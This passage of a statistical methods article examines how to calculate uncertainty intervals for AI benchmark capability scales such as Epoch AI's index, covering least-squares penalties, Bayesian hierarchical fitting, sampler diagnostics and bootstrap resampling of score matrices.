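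The fit has 1,324 scores and 253 parameters, which leaves 1,324 − 253 = 1,071 degrees of freedom. Maximum likelihood estimates σ² as loss/1,324, but the standard correction divides by 1,071 instead. Without this correction, every standard error is √(1,071/1,324) = 0.90 times its corrected value, or about 10% too small.

The true shortfall could be larger. Ho and colleagues report the fit's AIC, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for each parameter. If they calculated it in the usual way for least squares, as n ln(loss/n) plus twice the number of parameters, their value of −6,490 implies a mean squared residual of 0.0051, compared with 0.0098 in cross-validation. These correspond to typical errors of 7.1 and 9.9 percentage points. Dividing the loss by 1,071 instead of n raises the first figure to 7.9. Some of the remaining difference arises because cross-validation errors also include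 errors in the estimated parameters, so σ probably lies between 7.9 and 9.9 points. The correction also treats all models alike, although a model with four scores can pull the fit towards its own scores much more than a model with twenty.

### When joint estimates can be trusted

Haberman (1977) showed that joint estimates in the Rasch model converge to the true values if the numbers of test-takers and questions both grow. Chen and colleagues extend this result to incomplete matrices, provided, among other conditions, that the number of answers per test-taker grows faster than the logarithm of the number of test-takers. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that the estimates, with or without a penalty, still converge when the chance that a cell is filled falls as low as a constant times (log r)/r, where r is the number of test-takers.

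Calculating an interval also requires knowing how the errors are distributed. Chen and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, the estimates are approximately normal, so 1.96 standard errors on either side give a valid 95% interval. They tested this on 2,000 simulated data sets, each with 5,000 test-takers and 200 questions. Each test-taker answered 100 questions, and whole blocks of the matrix were empty. Coverage was close to 95% for both positions and difficulties. The typical error was 0.25 units for a position but only 0.05 for a difficulty, because each test-taker gave 100 answers while each question received at least 2,000.

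These results do not show that intervals from the Rosetta Stone fit would cover equally well. The Rasch model has no benchmark slopes to estimate. It also has no separate σ, because the variance of a right-or-wrong answer follows from its probability, so the Neyman–Scott error in σ cannot occur. Chen and colleagues also simulated answers from the same model they then fitted, whereas AI models have strengths and weaknesses that a single position does not capture.

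### Marginal and conditional likelihood

*Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) describes two standard ways to avoid the many-parameters problem when fitting the Rasch model in educational testing. Both estimate the difficulties without jointly estimating the test-takers' positions.

Conditional likelihood uses only the pattern of each person's answers, given how many they got right. In Andersen's example, we would take the people with one right answer and find the share who answered question 1 correctly. Under the Rasch model, the odds that they did are exp(gap), because the person's position cancels out. Odds of 2.72 to 1 therefore give a gap of 1, which is the true value.

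The cancellation works because, when all slopes are equal, the number of right answers contains all the information in the data about a person's position. When slopes differ, each right answer must be weighted by its question's slope, which is unknown. This form of conditional likelihood therefore requires equal slopes, and it also requires question-level answers. The ECI's data meet neither requirement.

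Marginal likelihood assumes that positions come from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averages the likelihood over it. In the Rosetta Stone fit, a mean and a variance would replace the 179 separate positions, reducing the number of parameters from 253 to 76. After estimating the benchmark parameters, the analyst would estimate each model's position from its scores.

This works with unequal slopes and whole-benchmark scores, but the assumed distribution is hard to defend for AI models. Students taking an exam in one year can be treated as a sample from one population, but models released between 2023 and 2025 improved steadily, and developers and evaluators chose which of them to test. If the assumed distribution also enters the final step, it pulls the newest models, which have the highest positions and often few scores, towards the average. Both methods mainly improve the estimates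 of the benchmarks, whereas readers of an index mostly want the positions. Chen and colleagues believe that both could be extended to incomplete matrices but say that their efficiency and the computation they require there need more study.

### What the penalty does

Joint maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate for a test-taker who gets everything right or everything wrong. The higher we place a model with only perfect scores, the better the fit, so its estimated position increases without limit. Chen and colleagues suggest capping the parameters at some large value. The L2 penalty of Ho and colleagues also keeps the estimate finite, because beyond some point raising the position increases the penalty more than it improves the fit.

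The estimate is then finite, but it depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. For example, a model might score 100% on four benchmarks that each have WeirdML's slope (about 1.9 per unit on the WinoGrande scale) and a difficulty at the point towards which the penalty pulls. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared position, the model ends up 1.03 units above that point, or about 25 ECI points, and its expected score on each benchmark is 88%, although it actually scored 100%. If the strength is lowered to 0.01, the same scores put the model 38 points above that point.

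The penalty causes some bias even in the middle of the curve. Suppose a model is 1 unit from the centre of the scale and has expected scores of 50% on four such benchmarks whose parameters are known. The same penalty pulls its estimated position back by about 0.1 units, or 2.4 ECI points, which is roughly one standard error. The penalty also adds to the curvature of the loss, which narrows the interval. If σ is 0.10, a nominal 95% interval calculated from that curvature would contain the true position only 84% of the time.

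The penalty has little effect when a model has enough scores, and the bias is negligible for a model with eight scores near 50% on steep benchmarks. How much the bias matters in the Rosetta Stone fit depends not only on the stated penalty strength of 0.1 but also on unstated details, such as whether the penalty also applies to the slopes.

### The 5% error bars

To get the error bars on their chart of positions and difficulties, Ho and colleagues perturbed one model's position until the loss had risen by 5% and used the size of that perturbation as the error bar, rather than calculating it from standard errors. They did the same for benchmark difficulties. The bars show roughly which values the data constrain poorly, and Ho and colleagues use them this way when they point out that the hardest benchmarks have the most uncertain difficulties.

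The bars are much harder to interpret as intervals. If the errors are independent and equally large, and every other parameter is re-optimised after each perturbation, a 95% interval ends where the loss has risen by 3.84σ². Since σ² is the loss divided by 1,071, that is a rise of 3.84/1,071, or 0.36%. A 5% rise is 53.6σ², which corresponds to a distance of √53.6, or 7.3, standard errors. Bars of that length would be nearly four times as long as a 95% interval and would almost never miss the true value.

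The 5% rule would give a 95% interval only in a fit with about 77 degrees of freedom (3.84/0.05). In larger data sets, it can lengthen a model's bar even when the model's position is no less certain. If the matrix grew to four times its size, but one model's own scores and its benchmarks' parameters stayed the same, the total loss, and therefore 5% of it, would be about four times as large, and that model's bar would double in length.

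The calculation changes if the other parameters stay fixed. They appear to, since the chart's caption mentions moving one model's position but not refitting. However, the caption also describes measuring the distance between the whole original and perturbed sets of values, which would be unnecessary if only one value had moved. The code would settle the question, and Epoch AI lists it as a public repository named benchmark-stitching.

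If the other parameters were held fixed, each bar extends 7.3 of the smaller standard errors, which ignore uncertainty in those parameters. The bar's coverage then depends on how much larger the model's full standard error is. For GPT-5 in our four-model chain, the full standard error was 2.7 times the smaller one, so a bar would extend 2.7 full standard errors and cover the true value about 99% of the time. For a model whose full standard error was ten times the smaller one, coverage would be only about 54%. Without the full standard errors, readers can't tell whether a bar is too long or too short.

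## Fitting with a Bayesian hierarchical model

For the current index, Epoch AI keeps the logistic curve but fits it with a Bayesian model. Least squares gives one best set of parameter values, whereas the Bayesian fit gives thousands of plausible sets, known as posterior draws. Each draw contains a position for every model and a difficulty, a slope and a noise level for every benchmark. Values that explain the scores well appear in more draws. The spread of a model's position across the draws gives its interval, without the need to hold other parameters fixed or choose a threshold such as the 5% rise in the loss. Alexander Barry, a statistician, wrote up a Bayesian version of the index and joined Epoch in May 2026 to manage it, as he announced in *Joining Epoch AI and linkpost*.

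### The noise around the curve

Epoch assumes that scores scatter around their expected value μ according to a beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1:

score(m, b) ~ Beta(μφ_b, (1 − μ)φ_b), where φ_b = (1 − 4σ_b²) / (4σ_b²)

The sign ~ means "has the distribution", and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The larger φ_b is, the closer the scores stay to μ. With σ_b = 0.10, φ_b is 0.96/0.04 = 24, so the distribution is Beta(12, 12) at an expected score of 50% and Beta(22.8, 1.2) at 95%. The standard deviation falls from 10 percentage points at 50% to 4.4 at 95%. A normal distribution centered on 95% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points would put 31% of its probability on scores above 100%.

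This strongly affects intervals near the ends of the curve. Under least squares, a single score of 95% on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope gave a profile interval with no upper end. With beta noise and a flat prior on the position (and difficulty and slope known, as before), the 90% interval runs from about 9 to 24 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. A model much further up would almost always score above 99%, so the 95% score is strong evidence against such positions. The distribution is still lopsided, with the most probable position 12.6 points above the difficulty and the posterior mean, which Epoch reports, 14.9 points above it.

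The beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch clips all scores to the range from 0.001 to 0.999. For a model with one perfect score on the same benchmark, the 90% interval runs from about 16 to 35 points above the benchmark's difficulty. A perfect score alone does not determine how far above the benchmark a model is, so the upper end of the interval comes from the clipping and the assumed shape of the noise. Clipping at 0.9999 instead would move the interval to about 18 to 38 points.

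Other noise models are much more sensitive to this choice. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures capability to build a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, models ln(s / (1 − s)) directly, after moving scores of exactly 0 or 1 inward by 0.001. In such a model, one perfect score on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope implies a position 33 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty. If the score were moved inward by 0.0001 instead, the implied position would be 44 points above it.

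Benchmarks with less noise contribute more to a model's position. One with 5 points of noise counts four times as much as one with 10 points and the same slope. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as giving more weight to the benchmarks that carry the most signal, which partly refers to this effect. Benchmarks that agree with the general pattern get low noise estimates and thus more weight, while a test of some unusual skill gets a high noise estimate and has little influence, even if its scores are perfectly reproducible.

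### Flat priors and the two constraints

The priors on positions and difficulties are flat from −50 to 50 on a raw scale where the typical benchmark slope is 1. If the typical slope in ECI units is between WeirdML's 0.08 and ARC-AGI's 0.21, one raw unit is 5 to 12 ECI points, and the prior covers at least 480 points. Published positions occupy only a small part of that range, so its bounds should not affect the intervals.

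Unlike an L2 penalty, a flat prior also does not pull models towards the average. A penalty of λ times the squared position has the same effect as a normal prior with a standard deviation of σ/√λ. If σ is 0.10 and λ is 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.32 units on the WinoGrande scale, or about 8 ECI points, which would be a very strong prior. However, Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives a formula for Epoch's earlier least-squares method that divides the 0.1 by the number of fitted parameters. With the 253 parameters of the Rosetta Stone fit, λ would be 0.0004 and the equivalent prior would have a standard deviation of about 120 ECI points. If Ho and colleagues used the same formula, their penalty hardly moved models with scores in the middle of the curve, and the biases calculated in the previous section for an undivided 0.1 do not apply to their fit.

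Flat priors make intervals wider. Epoch uses no information about release date, developer or computing power, so a model with few informative scores has a wide interval even if its predecessors are well measured.

During the fit, Epoch fixes the zero and unit of the raw scale by requiring the difficulties to sum to 0 and the slopes to multiply to 1. These constraints do not change the width of the published intervals, because Epoch later rescales each draw to the ECI's two anchor models.

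### How a benchmark with five scores borrows from the rest

Epoch gives the benchmarks' slopes a shared prior, in which their logarithms follow a normal distribution. It estimates the standard deviation of that distribution, τ_α, from the data. τ_α has its own prior, centred at 0.5. At that value, 90% of slopes lie between 0.44 and 2.3 times the typical slope. The noise levels have a similar shared prior, whose typical value Epoch also estimates from the data.

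If τ_α were zero, all benchmarks would have the same slope, and if it were very large, each benchmark's slope would depend only on its own scores. Estimating τ_α leads to a compromise called partial pooling. The slope of a benchmark with many scores depends mostly on those scores, while a benchmark with few scores gets a slope closer to the typical value.

Suppose a new benchmark has five scores that scatter around the fitted curve by only 3 percentage points (0.03). Fitting the difficulty and the slope leaves three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise, so the standard error of the estimate is about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. If the typical noise on other benchmarks is 0.10, and its spread across them is also 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the two values get equal weight and the pooled estimate is √(0.03 × 0.10) = 0.055.

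For the slope, suppose the five models have capabilities of 149, 150, 151, 152 and 153, all score around 50%, and the best-fitting slope is 0.20. With the pooled noise, that slope has a standard error of 0.07, or 35% of its value. The other benchmarks have a typical slope of 0.13, with a spread of 0.5 in the logarithm of the slope, so the estimate from the benchmark's own scores gets about two thirds of the weight and the pooled slope is 0.17.

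| | Five scores alone (90% interval) | Typical of other benchmarks | After pooling (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.030 (0.013–0.068) | 0.10 | 0.055 (0.031–0.098) |
| Slope | 0.20 (0.11–0.35) | 0.13 | 0.17 (0.11–0.28) |

If the benchmark had 50 scores with the same 3 points of scatter, its own scores would get 96% of the weight in the noise estimate, and the estimate would be 0.031.

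Pooling makes this benchmark's slope more certain but models' positions less certain. When a model's position is estimated from one score near 50%, pooling raises the standard error from 0.6 to 1.3 ECI points. The larger figure is more believable because five scores can easily fall close to a curve by chance. If the five scores had scattered around the curve by 25 percentage points instead, pooling would have lowered the noise estimate to 0.16 and narrowed the intervals of the models that took the benchmark.

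Pooling information across test-takers has a more predictable effect. The tutorial *Understanding credible intervals (using baseball statistics)* (2015) does this to estimate batting averages for 20 players. For players with no hits in three or six attempts, the credible interval is much narrower than an ordinary confidence interval, while for players with many attempts the two are nearly identical. Epoch pools the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels but not the models' positions, so the ECI's intervals don't narrow in this way.

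### Pooling question-level answers

*HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, applies partial pooling to individual answers. Luettgau and colleagues give each answer a probability p of being right and express ln(p / (1 − p)) as a sum of effects, such as those of the model, domain and subdomain. A low score on one reasoning benchmark therefore lowers the estimates for other reasoning benchmarks. They recommend the approach particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, since many conventional tests need at least 20 to 30 per group.

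When Luettgau and colleagues compared two language models across several subdomains, the hierarchical fit found differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, and its advantage was in describing the size and uncertainty of each difference. It helped more on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents, where models solved many tasks either every time or never. A simple binomial model handles such data badly because it assumes tasks of the same difficulty level have the same chance of success. A beta-binomial model, which lets that chance vary between tasks, fitted better.

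Question-level answers would also help separate the sources of error that σ_b combines in the ECI, but Epoch doesn't have them for many benchmarks.

### What the admission rule does to the widest intervals

Epoch requires a model to have four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which excludes models whose intervals would mostly reflect the clipping and the assumed noise. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. The requirement does not guarantee a narrow interval. Even when the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes are known, four scores of 90% with 10 percentage points of noise give a 90% interval about 5 ECI points wide on benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope and about 14 ECI points wide on benchmarks with WeirdML's slope.

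The rule affects comparisons between editions of the index. If Epoch drops its most poorly measured models, the average published interval gets narrower even though no model is measured better. If a new leading model scores above 90% on most existing benchmarks, the rule could also keep it out of the index until someone runs it on harder ones.

### Drawing from the posterior

With 264 models and 59 benchmarks, the posterior has about 440 dimensions, far too many to calculate it at every point on a grid. Epoch instead uses the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) in the Python library PyMC. The sampler moves from one set of parameter values to the next so that, in the long run, it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each move, it gives the current values a random push, takes many small steps guided by the slope of the posterior, and stops when the path starts to turn back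 on itself.

The strong correlations between capability, difficulty and slope slow the sampler down. If the hardest benchmarks are harder than we thought, the leading models must also be more capable to have achieved the same scores. Plausible combinations of values therefore lie along a narrow ridge. For two parameters with a correlation of 0.99, the ridge is 14 times as long as it is wide. The sampler's steps must be short enough for the ridge's width, so it needs many steps to travel the ridge's length.

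The mass matrix sets the scale of the sampler's steps. PyMC's default matrix is diagonal, so it scales each parameter separately and cannot align the steps with a ridge formed by correlated parameters. Epoch found that this works but takes about 12,000 draws per chain, where a chain is one independent run of the sampler. It now runs a short pilot first, with four chains of 1,000 tuning steps and 1,000 draws each, and uses those draws to estimate the correlations for a dense mass matrix, which can align the steps with the ridge. The main fit then needs only 500 tuning steps and 1,000 draws in each of the four chains. Epoch reports that this saves time without changing the results.

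Before accepting a fit, Epoch checks three things:

- **Divergences.** A divergence occurs when the sampler's calculated path goes badly wrong, usually where the posterior bends sharply. The sampler may then be missing part of the posterior, which can make intervals too narrow. Epoch accepts none.
- **Effective sample size.** Successive draws resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may be worth only 200 independent ones. Epoch requires an effective sample size of at least 400 for every parameter. For a model with a 90% interval 6 points wide, an effective size of 400 gives the posterior mean a sampling error of about 0.09 points and each end of the interval one of about 0.2 points. Epoch's threshold is for the "bulk" version of this measure, which mainly describes the middle of the distribution, so the ends could be less accurate than that.
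- **R-hat.** This measure compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 if all chains found the same distribution. If two chains centred on 150 and two on 154, each with a standard deviation of 2, R-hat would be about 1.5. Epoch's limit is 1.01.

If a fit fails, Epoch repeats it with up to 16,000 draws per chain. As a last resort, Epoch returns to the diagonal matrix and uses up to 32,000 draws per chain.

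A fit that passes these checks has probably explored the posterior of Epoch's statistical model. The checks don't test whether scores follow a beta distribution or whether one position per AI model is enough. They can also miss a second solution if all four chains end up in the first.

### What a 90% credible interval asserts

Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1-mini at 136.6, with a 90% interval from 133.0 to 138.0. If this is interpreted as a credible interval, there is a 5% probability that the model's true position is below 133.0 and a 5% probability that it is above 138.0. Epoch's interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. With 4,000 draws of a model's position, sorted from lowest to highest, those percentiles would be roughly the 200th and 3,800th draws.

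An analyst can also use the same posterior draws to report the probability that a model has crossed a safety threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a threshold of 25% correct answers on some dangerous task and ask whether a result of 24.9% is harmless and one of 25.1% risky. The probability that the model has crossed the threshold is close to one half in both cases.

The 90% applies to each model's interval separately. Even if every assumption holds, we should expect about 26 of the 262 models with an interval to have a true position outside it. The fit treats all scores as independent given the positions and benchmark parameters, which is certainly not exactly true. Epoch AI avoids the most obvious duplication by using only the newer FrontierMath score when a model was tested on both versions, but related benchmarks still share errors, which makes the intervals too narrow.

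Later calculations can carry the uncertainty forward by reusing the draws. For its indices of mathematics and software engineering, Epoch AI fixes the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes at their values in one draw, re-estimates the models' positions, and repeats this, typically for 1,000 draws. *The Price of Intelligence* calculates its price index once for each draw of the capability scores. It then combines the results using Rubin's rules, under which the total variance is essentially the average variance within a draw plus the variance between draws. Using only the average capability scores would leave out the variance between draws.

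### For and against stronger priors

Epoch could narrow its intervals by including more background knowledge in its statistical model, such as the tendency of new releases to improve on their predecessors. Suppose earlier releases suggest that a new AI model will be at 156, with a standard error of 3, while its own few scores give an estimate of 150, also with a standard error of 3. Combining the two gives 153 with a standard error of 2.1, so the interval is 30% narrower than one based on the scores alone.

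If the prior is right on average, this makes estimates more accurate, especially for new models with few scores. Luettgau and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood, which leaves the prior out, in effect assumes a uniform one. They see written-out priors as a way to make assumptions visible, but they also list the choice of prior as an extra degree of freedom for the analyst. In the example above, if the new release really is a step back and its true position is 150, the prior moves the estimate 3 points in the wrong direction and also narrows the interval.

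A prior that assumes each release improves on the last also makes an index of progress partly circular, because some of the measured improvement comes from the prior. Epoch's flat priors on positions avoid this, and they seem the better choice for an index that people use to judge whether progress is speeding up. Priors on slopes and noise levels are easier to defend, since few readers care about those values themselves and the data mostly determine how strong the pooling is.

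The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had less choice when it built its four-axis version of the ECI, published in September 2026. This version gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark a weight for each ability. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Only 6% of the cells in the score matrix were filled, so many combinations of abilities and weights explained the scores equally well. Without strong priors, 12 runs of the sampler split between two different sets of axes and produced 778 divergences.

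The Lab then added a fixed ordering of its human test-takers. A domain expert had to be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as any one of its members. The runs were still split between different sets of axes. They gave the same set only after the Lab also added a mild prior that each release in a model family improves on the one before, and by more after a longer gap. The model with both priors also predicted left-out scores better than the model without them, by 107 in log predictive score with a standard error of 18, so the priors added information.

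This approach also has a drawback. One axis mainly reflects older question-answering benchmarks that nobody has run on recent leading models, so those models' positions on it come from the prior. The Lab therefore left the axis out of its forecasts.

### When the runs find two solutions

Even with both priors, six of the ten final runs converged to one solution and four to another. Both solutions have the same axes and fit the scores equally well, but they place the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. On the axis for agentic work, the human groups are on average 2.71 units lower in the second solution. The positions of the leading AI models barely change between solutions, but on the axis for abstract puzzles these models are above the average human in the first solution and below in the second.

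The intervals then depend on which runs the analyst uses. Suppose a human group has a standard deviation of 0.5 within each solution, and we call its centre in the first solution 0 and its centre in the second −2.71. Three ways of reporting it give very different results:

| Runs used | Mean | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six runs only | 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The four runs only | −2.7 | −3.5 to −1.9 | 1.6 |
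| All ten together | −1.1 | −3.3 to 0.7 | 4.0 |

Using only the six runs gives a narrow interval that leaves out a solution that fits equally well. Using all ten gives an interval almost two and a half times as wide, with a mean that is improbable under both solutions. R-hat for the ten runs would be about 3, so the analyst would at least notice the problem.

Pooling all ten runs also assumes that the second solution has a probability of 40%, which the data do not show. When runs cannot cross from one solution to the other, the share that ends up in each depends largely on where they started. If the second solution had a probability of 4%, the combined 90% interval would run from about −1.2 to 0.8 and exclude nearly all of the second solution. Weighting the solutions properly requires a sampler that moves between them or a separate calculation of each one's total posterior probability.

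The Lab bases its main forecasts on the six runs and reports the other four separately. This is more informative than one pooled interval because readers can see which conclusions hold in both solutions. The main intervals greatly understate the uncertainty in conclusions about how humans compare with AI.

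## Resampling models, benchmarks and questions

The bootstrap assumes less than the Bayesian intervals in the previous section, which assume that scores scatter around the curve independently and in a known pattern. An analyst draws many artificial data sets, called replicates, from the real one, fits the whole scale to each, and records how much a model's position varies across the fits. The resulting interval covers different sources of uncertainty depending on whether the analyst draws questions, single scores, benchmarks or models.

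### The procedure

For a scale like the ECI, the bootstrap has five steps:

1. Choose the unit to draw, for example the benchmark.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, with replacement. A draw of 38 from 38 benchmarks typically includes 24 different ones, some of them two or three times.
3. Refit every position, difficulty and slope. Keeping the difficulties at their original values would leave out the error in estimating them.
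4. Put the refit back on the anchors, using C′ = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet), where C_Sonnet and C_GPT-5 are the positions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in that refit.
5. Record all positions and repeat several hundred times. A model's 90% percentile interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its recorded positions.

In a least-squares fit, drawing a benchmark twice has the same effect as doubling the weight on its squared residuals, so the code only needs a weight for each score.

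Without step 4, arbitrary differences in zero and unit between refits would widen the intervals. But the step also passes the anchors' errors on to the other models' positions. The anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 0.84 units apart on the WinoGrande scale. If one replicate puts them only 0.70 apart, rescaling stretches all distances by a fifth and moves a model from 162.5 to 169.

Whether to resample models, benchmarks or questions matters more than the number of replicates. With 500 replicates, the 5th percentile is roughly the 25th lowest value. If the replicate estimates follow a bell curve and their 90% interval is 5 ECI points wide, each end of the interval has a random error of about 0.14 points.

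### What each unit measures

| Unit drawn | Question the interval answers | Main error it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Questions within each benchmark | Would the position change with new questions of the same kind? | Setup, and the model's particular strengths |
| Single scores | Would it change if every score were a separate draw? | Errors that several scores share |
| Benchmarks | Would it change with other benchmarks of the same kind? | The choice of the other models |
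| Models | Would it change if other models had calibrated the benchmarks? | Error in the model's own scores |
| Benchmarks and models | Would it change with other benchmarks and other calibrating models? | Kinds of work that no benchmark covers |

Resampling questions requires each model's result on each question. Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Messier* that Epoch releases only totals per benchmark. Their corpus has 923,158 records covering 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks. Capability scores estimated from it rank models much as the ECI does (rank correlation 0.84), so question-level resampling is feasible for a broad scale.

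In each resample, the analyst should draw the same questions for every model. Krsteski and colleagues cite a finding that models with identical accuracy can disagree on 16% to 66% of the questions. Suppose two models each get half of GPQA's 198 questions right and disagree on 16% of them. The standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.16/198), or 2.8 percentage points. Drawing questions separately for each model would give 5.0 points.

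Resampling only models captures little of the uncertainty in a single model's position, because that model's own scores are the same in every replicate that includes it. If 34 other models with known positions took each of its benchmarks, the interval would be about a sixth as wide as it should be.

For claims about general capability, the benchmark is the natural unit to resample, though related benchmarks should be drawn together. For example, a bootstrap that draws the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately treats them as independent evidence.

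The bootstrap may also need to keep whole categories of benchmarks together. Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. As a rough calculation, suppose general capability accounts for 0.68 of the variance in each benchmark and the category for another 0.11. The category then accounts for about a third (0.11/0.32) of the variance that general capability leaves unexplained. Benchmarks in the same category would therefore have departures from the curve that correlate at about 0.3, as in the earlier example with eight benchmarks. Drawing categories as blocks would account for this correlation, but a bootstrap with only five or six blocks is unreliable.

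### Scores that share a model and a benchmark

*Bootstrapping for Evaluation*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the usual advice for dependent data, which is to resample whole groups, such as all the test examples from one conversation. This is harder with a score matrix because every score belongs to both a model and a benchmark, so keeping the scores for one together splits up the scores for the other.

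The simplest example is the average score in a full matrix of M models and K benchmarks. Each score is the sum of an overall mean, a model effect with variance V_m, a benchmark effect with variance V_b and a remainder with variance V_r. All the effects are independent. The table gives the approximate variance of the average and each bootstrap's estimate of it. The last column shows values for 180 models and 40 benchmarks, with standard deviations of 15 percentage points for models, 20 for benchmarks and 10 for the remainder.

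| | Variance of the average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| True value | V_m/M + V_b/K + V_r/(MK) | 3.4 points |
| Drawing single scores | (V_m + V_b + V_r)/(MK) | 0.3 points |
| Drawing models | V_m/M + V_r/(MK) | 1.1 points |
| Drawing benchmarks | V_b/K + V_r/(MK) | 3.2 points |
| Drawing both | V_m/M + V_b/K + 3V_r/(MK) | 3.4 points |

Resampling individual scores treats all 7,200 as independent and gives an interval less than a tenth as wide as it should be. Most of the true error comes from having only 40 benchmarks, and adding more models would not reduce that part.

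McCullagh (2000), in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays*, proved that no bootstrap gets this variance exactly right, even for a simple average. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) gives a good approximation. It draws models and benchmarks separately, then weights each score by the number of times its model was drawn multiplied by the number of times its benchmark was drawn. Owen showed that this works well on average even for uneven, mostly empty matrices, such as customers' ratings of products. The method counts the remainder three times, so its intervals tend to be too wide. This hardly matters in the example, but if the remainder were the only source of error, the interval would be √3 ≈ 1.7 times too wide.

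The fit of a linked scale already estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. The shared errors that remain occur when several models depart from the fitted curve in the same way, as the Gemini models do with their unusually good scores on GeoBench. These errors matter much more for averages over many models than for a single model's position.

Suppose 20 reasoning models each have scores on the same eight benchmarks. The scores depart from the curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a quarter of the variance is common to all 20 models on a given benchmark. One model's average departure over the eight benchmarks has a standard error of 10/√8 = 3.5 points, whether we resample individual scores or whole benchmarks. For the average of all 20 models, resampling individual scores gives 10/√160 = 0.8 points. The correct standard error is √(25/8 + 75/160)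 = 1.9 points, because the common part averages out over only eight benchmarks. Resampling individual scores is therefore acceptable for one model's position in this case, but it would greatly overstate how precisely we know the gap between reasoning models and older ones.

To estimate the uncertainty in one model's position with the pigeonhole bootstrap, the analyst keeps that model in every replicate and resamples the other models. Otherwise the model would be missing from 37% of the replicates.

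### When replicates lose information

A model with many scores loses some benchmarks in every replicate but usually keeps plenty, while a model with few scores can lose nearly all of them. If we draw 59 benchmarks with replacement from a set of 59, a model with only four results, the minimum Epoch AI accepts, keeps none of them in 1.6% of replicates and only one in another 12%. A 90% interval leaves out 5% of replicates on each side, so the replicates with one result or none can determine where it ends.

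For example, a model might score 50% on two benchmarks with ARC-AGI's slope and difficulties of 143 and 145, and 97% on two easy benchmarks with WeirdML's slope and a difficulty of 114.5. The easy benchmarks alone would put it at 158, but a model at 144 should already score 91% on them, so a least-squares fit to all four scores puts it at about 144. In 12% of the replicates that include the model, both harder benchmarks are missing and its estimated position rises to 158. The percentile interval therefore runs from about 143 to 158, even though a model at 158 should score about 95% on the two harder benchmarks, where this one scored 50%.

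Percentile intervals can also be too narrow for such models. If four measurements happen to agree closely, so will every set of four drawn from them with replacement, and there are only 35 different sets. When the measurements are independent and normally distributed, a nominal 90% percentile interval for their average covers the true value only about 75% of the time. When Ho and colleagues lowered the number of benchmarks a model needed, more models got implausibly high or low positions, which is a sign of the same weakness.

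A replicate can also split the matrix into unconnected parts. In the four-model example from the first section, only GPT-4o mini links Llama 2-70B to the newer models. If we draw four models with replacement, GPT-4o mini is missing from 32% of replicates, and those replicates contain no information about the distance between Llama 2-70B and GPT-5. A least-squares fit with an L2 penalty still returns a distance, because the penalty pulls both parts towards the same centre. The code should therefore check that the scores in each replicate connect all of its models and benchmarks.

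Resampling rarely splits a large matrix into big pieces, but individual benchmarks can lose their links to the others. In the corpus of Krsteski and colleagues, 10 of the 30 benchmarks have results from only five agents (an agent is a model with its scaffold). When agents are resampled, each of these benchmarks keeps at most one of its five agents in about 6% of replicates, and one agent is too few to estimate the benchmark's slope.

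Duplicates cause a different problem in a hierarchical fit. If the code enters a benchmark drawn three times as three separate benchmarks, the fit treats their identical slopes as independent evidence about how much slopes vary. If it enters them as one benchmark with three copies of every score, the fit understates the uncertainty in that benchmark's slope and noise. Least squares avoids both problems because it estimates each slope without reference to the others.

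Resampling can also leave out anchors. If each replicate draws 38 benchmarks with replacement, 36% of replicates would omit WinoGrande, the anchor in the Rosetta Stone fit. For the ECI, if each replicate draws 264 models with replacement, 60% would omit at least one of the two anchor models. The usual solution is to keep the anchors in every replicate and measure all other positions relative to them.

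Discarding replicates in which a model or a link is missing makes the intervals too narrow, because it removes the cases where the data were weakest. It is better to give each benchmark a random weight from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 instead of a whole-number count. These weights have a variance of 1, almost the same as the counts, but they never reach zero, so no model loses all its scores and the matrix cannot split. In the example above, the harder benchmarks would almost always keep enough weight to hold the model near 144. The analyst can also draw a new score for each filled cell from the fitted noise distribution. This keeps every cell filled but relies on the assumptions about noise that the bootstrap was meant to avoid.

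### The Rosetta Stone subset test

Ho and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the choice of benchmarks by dropping a random subset and refitting the scale, rather than by bootstrapping. They repeated this 100 times. The median trend slope was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full fit, and 95% of the slopes lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

This range is called a confidence interval, but whether it is one depends on how many benchmarks were dropped. Suppose an estimate behaves like an average over K benchmarks whose individual values have variance S². The full estimate then has variance S²/K, and an estimate from a random subset of m benchmarks varies around it with variance (S²/m)(1 − m/K). The second variance is (K − m)/m times the first.

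The ratio is 1 only if the subset contains half the benchmarks. If the analyst drops just a few, the subsets are nearly identical to each other, so their estimates agree closely even when a new set of benchmarks would give a very different answer. The formula should hold roughly for the trend slope, although the slope is not a simple average. The next table shows how the formula changes the reported range, which extends about 0.105 units on either side of its centre.

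| Benchmarks dropped out of 38 | Variance ratio | Corrected 95% interval |
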